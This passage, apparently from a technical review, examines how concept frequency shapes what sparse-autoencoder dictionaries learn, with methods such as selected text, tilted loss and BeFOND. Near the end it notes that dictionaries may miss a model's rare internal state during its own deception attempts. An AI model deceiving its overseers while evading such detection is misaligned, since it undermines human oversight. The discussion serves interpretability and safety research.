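The researchers also tested versions of OLMo saved at eight points during training. Relations common enough to pass the threshold after 41 billion tokens usually had good linear representations by then, whereas some rare ones still lacked them after two trillion. Training length alone therefore can't explain the pattern. But the researchers didn't change the training data, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways; for example, facts about countries may be more regular than facts about stars.

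When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 per cent of the time, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The linear map for this relation had a causality score of only 44 per cent, so the model had learned many rare facts that a single linear map did not capture. Methods that look for linear structure, such as sparse autoencoders, could miss these facts.

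Merullo and colleagues also used measures of linearity to estimate how often an object appears in the training data. For relations not used in the fitting, about 70 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based only on the model's accuracy and confidence were little better than guessing the average. A formula fitted on OLMo also worked on GPT-J, with 65 per cent of estimates within a factor of ten. Individual errors could be large. Princess Diana's name appeared 27,094 times, but the formula estimated 5,826 from her pairing with Prince William and 131 from her pairing with Prince Harry.

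The study used no dictionary, so this result weakens the claim that frequency effects come only from the dictionary. It doesn't confirm the rule for latents, because a linear map between subjects and objects is not a feature for either one, and the study did not count features.

The threshold for latents is a share of tokens, so reaching a rarer concept takes a larger dictionary, while the threshold for relations is closer to a total number of joint appearances, which a rare pair can reach through longer training. In two trillion tokens, 1,000 appearances is one in two billion, compared with a threshold of about one in 12 million for the largest Claude dictionary. The comparison is rough because the models are different and a pair of names is rarer than either name alone, but it suggests that networks may have linear structure for things far too rare to get their own latent in current dictionaries.

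### An experiment to separate the two frequencies

Researchers would need to vary a concept's frequency in both the model's training text and the dictionary's training text to find out which one matters. They could train two small language models on text that differs only in which concepts are common. Half of a list of animals would be common and the other half rare in the first model's text, and the halves would swap in the second's. They would then train dictionaries on each model with each kind of text, making four combinations. All the dictionaries would need the same number of latents and training tokens, and each combination would need several random starts.

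If the dictionary's training text determines which animals have latents, changing that text should change which animals have them, whichever model the dictionary is trained on. If the network determines this instead, the animals with latents should vary with the model. Changing only the dictionary's text requires no new language model, so that half of the experiment would take much less compute. Random networks would provide a baseline for latents that appear without learning. To address the main objection fully, the researchers would also have to remove each latent's direction from the activations and check whether the model's predictions change.

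Edge angles would be better for testing density. Researchers could take the upright and 45-degree networks of Henderson and Serences and train dictionaries on each with both kinds of photograph. The theory in the previous section suggests what to expect. If latents follow the cube-root rule along a curve in activation space, their density per degree is

$$d(s) \propto \left(p_{\mathrm{dict}}(s)\, J(s)\right)^{1/3}$$

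Here p_dict(s) is the frequency of angle s in the dictionary's data, and J(s) is the layer's sensitivity at that angle. Sensitivity matters because each degree covers a longer stretch of the activation curve where the layer is more sensitive, and a longer stretch needs more latents.

Suppose upright photographs contain six times as many edges per degree near vertical and horizontal as near the diagonals, and rotated photographs reverse this. The table gives the predicted density near vertical and horizontal divided by the density near the diagonals. One column assumes the layer is equally sensitive to every angle. The other assumes its sensitivity follows the formula for maximum information, in which J(s) is proportional to the square of the frequency in the network's own training data.

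| Network's photographs | Dictionary's photographs | Equal sensitivity | Sensitivity follows the network's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Upright | 1.8 | 6 |
| Upright | Rotated | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Rotated | Upright | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Rotated | Rotated | 0.55 | 0.17 |

When the network and the dictionary use the same photographs, the right-hand column gives a density exactly proportional to frequency, which is an allocation exponent of 1. A researcher who tested only this combination might attribute that exponent entirely to the network, although a third of it would come from the dictionary's data. The mixed combinations separate the two contributions. The clearest evidence of the network's influence would be latents that still clustered at angles common in the network's training data but rare in the dictionary's. Measuring J(s) directly would be safer than assuming a formula for it, because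 sensitivity in the real networks dipped at the most common angles.

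## Using input frequency to decide where to search

Frequency may be useful even before anyone knows whether it acts through the network or through the dictionary's training text. Researchers could use it to decide how large a dictionary to train or which concepts need extra help in training. More ambitiously, they could use it to predict how many latents each region should have, then look where the actual number differs.

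### Choosing the size of a dictionary

By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, a sparse autoencoder needs about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has activations with 2,304 dimensions, so each latent needs 4,608 weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. A billion latents would need 4.6 trillion weights, over a thousand times as many as the model has.

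Templeton and colleagues note that the computation needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If the training text has to grow in proportion to the dictionary, as they suggest it might, the computation grows with the square of the dictionary's size. A dictionary with 80 times as many latents would then take 6,400 times as much computation.

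A researcher can also select the training text, which takes less compute. For illustration, suppose a concept has to occur 1,000 times in the training text for a dictionary to learn it. If the researcher collects text in which the same concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the dictionary would need about 100 million tokens of that text.

| | General text | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept | Once in 1 billion tokens | Once in 100,000 tokens |
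| Alive latents needed | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Weights, for Gemma 2 2B | 4.6 trillion | 460 million |
| Training tokens for 1,000 sightings | 1 trillion | 100 million |

The number of latents and the number of tokens both fall by a factor of 10,000, so the computation falls by a factor of 100 million. However, selection doesn't create new examples, so the 100 million selected tokens contain the same 1,000 mentions as the original trillion, or fewer if the search missed any.

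### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the threshold depends on frequency in the dictionary's training text. If it depends on frequency in the network's training text, selection changes nothing, because the network is already trained. Selection also cannot help if the network doesn't represent the concept.

It also assumes that the rule for general text holds for selected text. The allocation model depends on a feature's rank, meaning how many other features are more common. Under Zipf's law, a feature that occurs once in N tokens has a rank roughly proportional to N, so frequency can stand in for rank, but selected text may not follow Zipf's law. Text about a rare disease mentions the disease more often, but it also mentions more symptoms, drugs and hospital departments, and all of these compete for latents. Sparsity sets only a loose limit on how many features compete.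 If 300 features are active on each token, up to 30 million features could each occur once in 100,000 tokens, which is 300 times as many as the calculation allows.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a result that makes the role of competing features explicit. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few features, and they rank the features by frequency in the dictionary's own training data. A nearly optimal dictionary of m latents then recovers feature i if

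$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below m, and C is an unspecified constant. Selecting text therefore helps if it makes the target more common relative to all the features the dictionary has to leave out.

The theorem supports selecting text, but it guarantees much less than the rule of thumb predicts. If frequency falls as rank to the power −1.5, a dictionary of a million latents is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common features, up to a constant factor. Under Zipf's law, the features left out of a small dictionary together outweigh even the most common feature, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

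The same researchers also changed the dictionary's data while keeping the network fixed, which is the comparison the calculation needs. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions in one dictionary had a close match in another, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. This fits the theorem, but it doesn't show that the data caused the differences. Paulo and Belrose found that just 30 to 42 per cent of latents matched when they changed only the random starting weights, so chance could account for much of the mismatch. The networks were also embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and may not behave like the layers of a chatbot.

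### Dictionaries for a single subject

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used selected text to continue training an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. They began with a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search tool to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large collection of web pages. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionary on the whole collection.

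To test how well each dictionary covered rare words, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most strongly, then counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This evidence is indirect because a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

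Searching by meaning worked better than searching by shared words, and the gap was wider on physics text in a different format. Repeated training on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened results on text in the other format, which suggests that the dictionary was learning the papers' style as well as their content.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L over inputs, whereas their tilted version minimises

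$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one input, containing a rare concept, has a loss of 5. In ordinary training, the rare input gets 1 per cent of the weight in the next update. With t = 1 it gets 36 per cent, and with t = 5 almost all of it. But the tilt depends only on the loss, so a page of garbled text with the same loss would get the same boost. The researchers describe a trade-off in which tilted training covers more concepts but ordinary training gives more specific latents.

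The researchers' practical test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. In its training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers used specialised dictionaries to find and remove the latents that carried gender, and report a 12.5 per cent gain in accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst. This shows that a specialised dictionary can be useful within its subject, but it is weak evidence about rare concepts because gender is very common in biographies.

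*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. It bases this on dictionaries trained only on medical text, which left little of the variation in the activations unexplained. Their latents were also more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Gemma Scope, a public set of general dictionaries. But low unexplained variation cannot establish that a dictionary has learned every feature. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data explained most of the variation even when they had missed most of the features. Missing a condition that appears in one medical record in a million would barely change the total unexplained variation.

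*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) used the latents of a sparse autoencoder to choose training images for a classifier, favouring images with concepts that the chosen set still lacked. Training on a tenth of a collection of bird photographs, chosen this way, gave 42.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 35.6 per cent for a random tenth. However, some rare latents reflected quirks of a single image, and favouring rare concepts too strongly could reduce accuracy. The method therefore gives more credit to a concept that also appears in similar images. A researcher selecting text for a dictionary could apply the same check.

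### Removing frequency from the speed of learning

Selecting text and tilting the loss both change which dictionary is best. BeFOND, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026), instead changes how quickly training approaches the best dictionary.

The problem is easiest to see with one latent that doesn't overlap with any others. Its feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, its current direction is v, and the correct direction is v*. On inputs without the feature, the latent is inactive, so the error says nothing about its direction. Averaged over all inputs, gradient descent moves the direction at the rate

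$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\eta\, p\,(v - v^*)$$

where η is the learning rate. The remaining error shrinks as e^(−ηpt), so a feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to learn. This is the same kind of delay as in the simple image-copying network of Benjamin and colleagues.

A natural gradient divides each update by the Fisher information. Here this measures how much the dictionary's predictions change when v changes, instead of when a stimulus changes. Since v affects the predictions only when the latent is active, the Fisher information is also proportional to p. The two factors cancel:

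$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\eta\,(v - v^*)$$

The model now learns rare and common features at the same rate. With many overlapping latents, a table of how often each pair is active together replaces p. The cancellation is then approximate in real training, and exact only if the expected table matches the observed one and both stay fixed during the update.

Adam, the usual algorithm for training dictionaries, already makes part of this correction. It divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which under simple assumptions is proportional to the square root of p. In the SynthSAEBench test described earlier, the most common feature is 800 times as frequent as the rarest. Plain gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest, and an idealised version of Adam would take at least 28 times as long.

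*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares the methods on that test, using 16,384 latents and 16,384 true features. The scores below are F1 scores for the rarest quarter of the features. F1 is 1 if a latent is active exactly when its feature is present, and both misses and false alarms lower it. The modified versions revive inactive latents and use retuned settings.

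| Method | Original version (average of 3 runs) | Modified version (1 run) |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.95 | – |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | – |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.73 | – |
| ReLU | 0.52 | – |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |

BeFOND's advantage comes partly from correcting for frequency and partly from using repeated steps to work out which latents are active, so that one latent can suppress another that explains the same evidence. Matching Pursuit and the mean-field method also use repeated steps, and they scored well without a natural gradient. A separate comparison supports the frequency correction itself. With BeFOND's way of choosing active latents but a decoder trained by plain gradient descent, the score after 100,000 updates was still below the 0.28 that the full method reached after 1,000. Each version was tuned separately,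 but plain gradient descent is a weaker baseline than Adam, so the gain over normal practice is probably smaller.

The test also gives little evidence about very rare concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. But its rarest features each occur about once in 2,000 inputs, far more often than most of those billion would. BeFOND trained on batches of 2,048 inputs, so even the rarest feature appeared about once per batch. A concept found once in a billion tokens would appear in about one of every 490,000 such batches, and rescaling can't extract information about the concept from the batches that lack it.

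Faster learning also does not recover rare features when there are too few latents, because the natural gradient leads to the same best dictionary as ordinary training, and that dictionary omits them. BeFOND had one latent per true feature here. On the activations of Gemma 2 2B, its results kept improving up to about 524,000 latents while those of the other methods largely levelled off, but the tests averaged over many concepts and did not measure rare ones separately. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

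### Looking for mismatches

If frequency predicts how many latents a region should have, a region with many more or fewer may reveal something about the network. For a property such as edge angle, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the property's range into regions, and estimate the share p_k of the dictionary's training data that falls in each region k.
2. Train several dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights.
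3. Show each dictionary test inputs at every value of the property, and assign each responsive latent to the region where its response peaks.
4. Estimate the allocation exponent a from all regions except the one under examination. If the regions are equally wide and N latents respond to the property, the predicted number in region k is

$$n_k = N\,\frac{p_k^{\,a}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,a}}$$

5. Inspect a region if its average count differs from the prediction by more than the counts vary between dictionaries.

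A made-up example with 100 latents shows how much depends on the exponent.

| Share of the data | Latents found | Predicted, exponent 1 | Predicted, exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 40 | 30 |
| 30% | 26 | 30 | 27 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 10% | 18 | 10 | 19 |

If the exponent is 1, the rarest region has nearly twice as many latents as expected and deserves a closer look, but under the cube-root rule it has one fewer than expected, which needs no explanation. No experiment has established the exponent for real dictionaries, so researchers would have to estimate it from the same dictionaries they want to inspect. With only four regions, one unusual region can easily distort that estimate.

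The choice of scale causes a less obvious error. The proportional rule gives the same answer on any scale, because stretching part of an axis lowers the density of latents and the density of data by the same factor. With other exponents, the answer depends on the scale. For the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with the frequencies that Cacioli measured in web text, the cube-root rule assigns 3 per cent of the latents to the numbers from 1 to 10 on an ordinary number line, but 28 per cent on a logarithmic one. The proportional rule assigns them 18 per cent on both. According to the theory of quantisation, the right scale is distance along the curve that the activations trace, so the researcher has to measure the layer's sensitivity before making a prediction. Topics such as "medicine" have no scale, and the number of latents assigned to them depends on where the researcher draws the boundary.

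Errors in p carry over to the prediction. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to images and to several languages, so counting only the English name would underestimate how often its feature occurs. If the estimate for one small region is half the true value, the prediction for that region is also about half what it should be when the exponent is 1, but only about a fifth too low when it is 1/3. A low exponent reduces the effect of these errors, but it also makes the predictions closer to an even spread, so frequency is less useful for deciding where to search.

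The dictionary's design also affects the counts. Paulo and Belrose cite a finding that JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries split features more often than ReLU dictionaries do. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that a latent for words beginning with "a" fragmented as the dictionary grew, then recovered at larger sizes. The fragmentation disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per input as the largest. Predictions should therefore come from dictionaries with the same design and settings. Random differences between runs may matter less for counts than for individual latents, since two dictionaries could share few latents and still each place about 20 in the same region.

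Even a reliable mismatch has several possible explanations. A surplus of latents could mean the network represents the region in unusual detail, perhaps because errors there add a lot to the training loss, or it could mean some latents are redundant copies. A shortage could mean the network doesn't represent differences within the region, or that a few latents capture the whole region by varying their strengths. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by training a probe to predict the property within the region, and by removing the latents one at a time to see whether the network's output changes.

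Published studies have used parts of this procedure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* predicts from frequency rank alone which artificial features its 35 dictionaries contain. Song and colleagues related the number of latents to frequency, but only in artificial data. Gorton investigated gaps in a family of curve detectors, but did not use frequency to decide which gaps were surprising. None of these studies predicts a count for each region of a real network and then investigates the exceptions, so the procedure has no measured success rate.

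### When the important features are rare

The features that people most need to find may be rare. Muhamed and colleagues give detecting deception, spotting unusual patients and recognising under-represented groups as reasons to study rare concepts. A search guided by input frequency would mostly examine common features instead. This is a serious objection to such a search because importance can preserve a rare feature in a network but not in a dictionary, so the two are most likely to differ on rare, important features.

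Looking for mismatches does not solve this, because it has little power where few latents are expected. If a region is predicted to have 0.1 latents, it will usually have none. Even with a prediction of three, a region would be empty about 5 per cent of the time if latents fell at random. An empty region is informative only if the concept is common enough that we would expect the dictionary to have several latents for it.

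Counting words can also make a rare feature look common. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, all of which people often write about. But they warn that knowing about lies differs from lying. If a model has an internal state that accompanies its own attempts to deceive, that state might almost never occur while the model processes the text used to train the dictionary, however often that text mentions lies. To estimate the state's frequency, a researcher would need examples of the model trying to deceive rather than text that mentions deception.

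Frequency can still be useful as a warning. If a concept's frequency is well below a dictionary's threshold, the absence of a latent is almost no evidence about whether the network represents the concept. A supervised probe is a better test in that case, because the researcher can write or collect as many examples as needed, however rare the concept is in ordinary text.

Comparisons of the two tools support this reply for concepts that someone can name. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues summarise a study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) of 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers that used a dictionary's latents did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In a separate comparison on 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including a probe and a plain written prompt, outperformed the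 dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

There is less evidence that probes can detect very rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested probes only on the more common features of SynthSAEBench. Accuracy would be a misleading measure for rarer ones, since a probe that never responds is 99.95 per cent accurate on a feature present in one input in 2,000. False alarms are also a problem when a probe runs on ordinary text. A probe that wrongly responds to one token in a thousand will produce about a million false alarms for every real occurrence of a concept found once in a billion tokens.

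The reply also fails for features that nobody has thought of, which are the main reason to use a sparse autoencoder. A specialised dictionary partly solves this problem, because researchers need to choose only a subject rather than a specific concept. Muhamed and colleagues needed five biographies to find suitable text for their classifier test. Frequency can help researchers choose the subject, because a subject that makes up a tiny share of the general training text probably has few latents in a general dictionary.

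Input frequency does not show which rare concepts matter. Suppose the largest Claude dictionary used each of its 12 million alive latents for a different concept, starting with the most common. It would still lack 988 million of the billion most common concepts, and most of those would be harmless, such as the name of a particular coffee shop. Researchers have to choose among them on other grounds, such as how much damage a model could do if it handled a concept badly.
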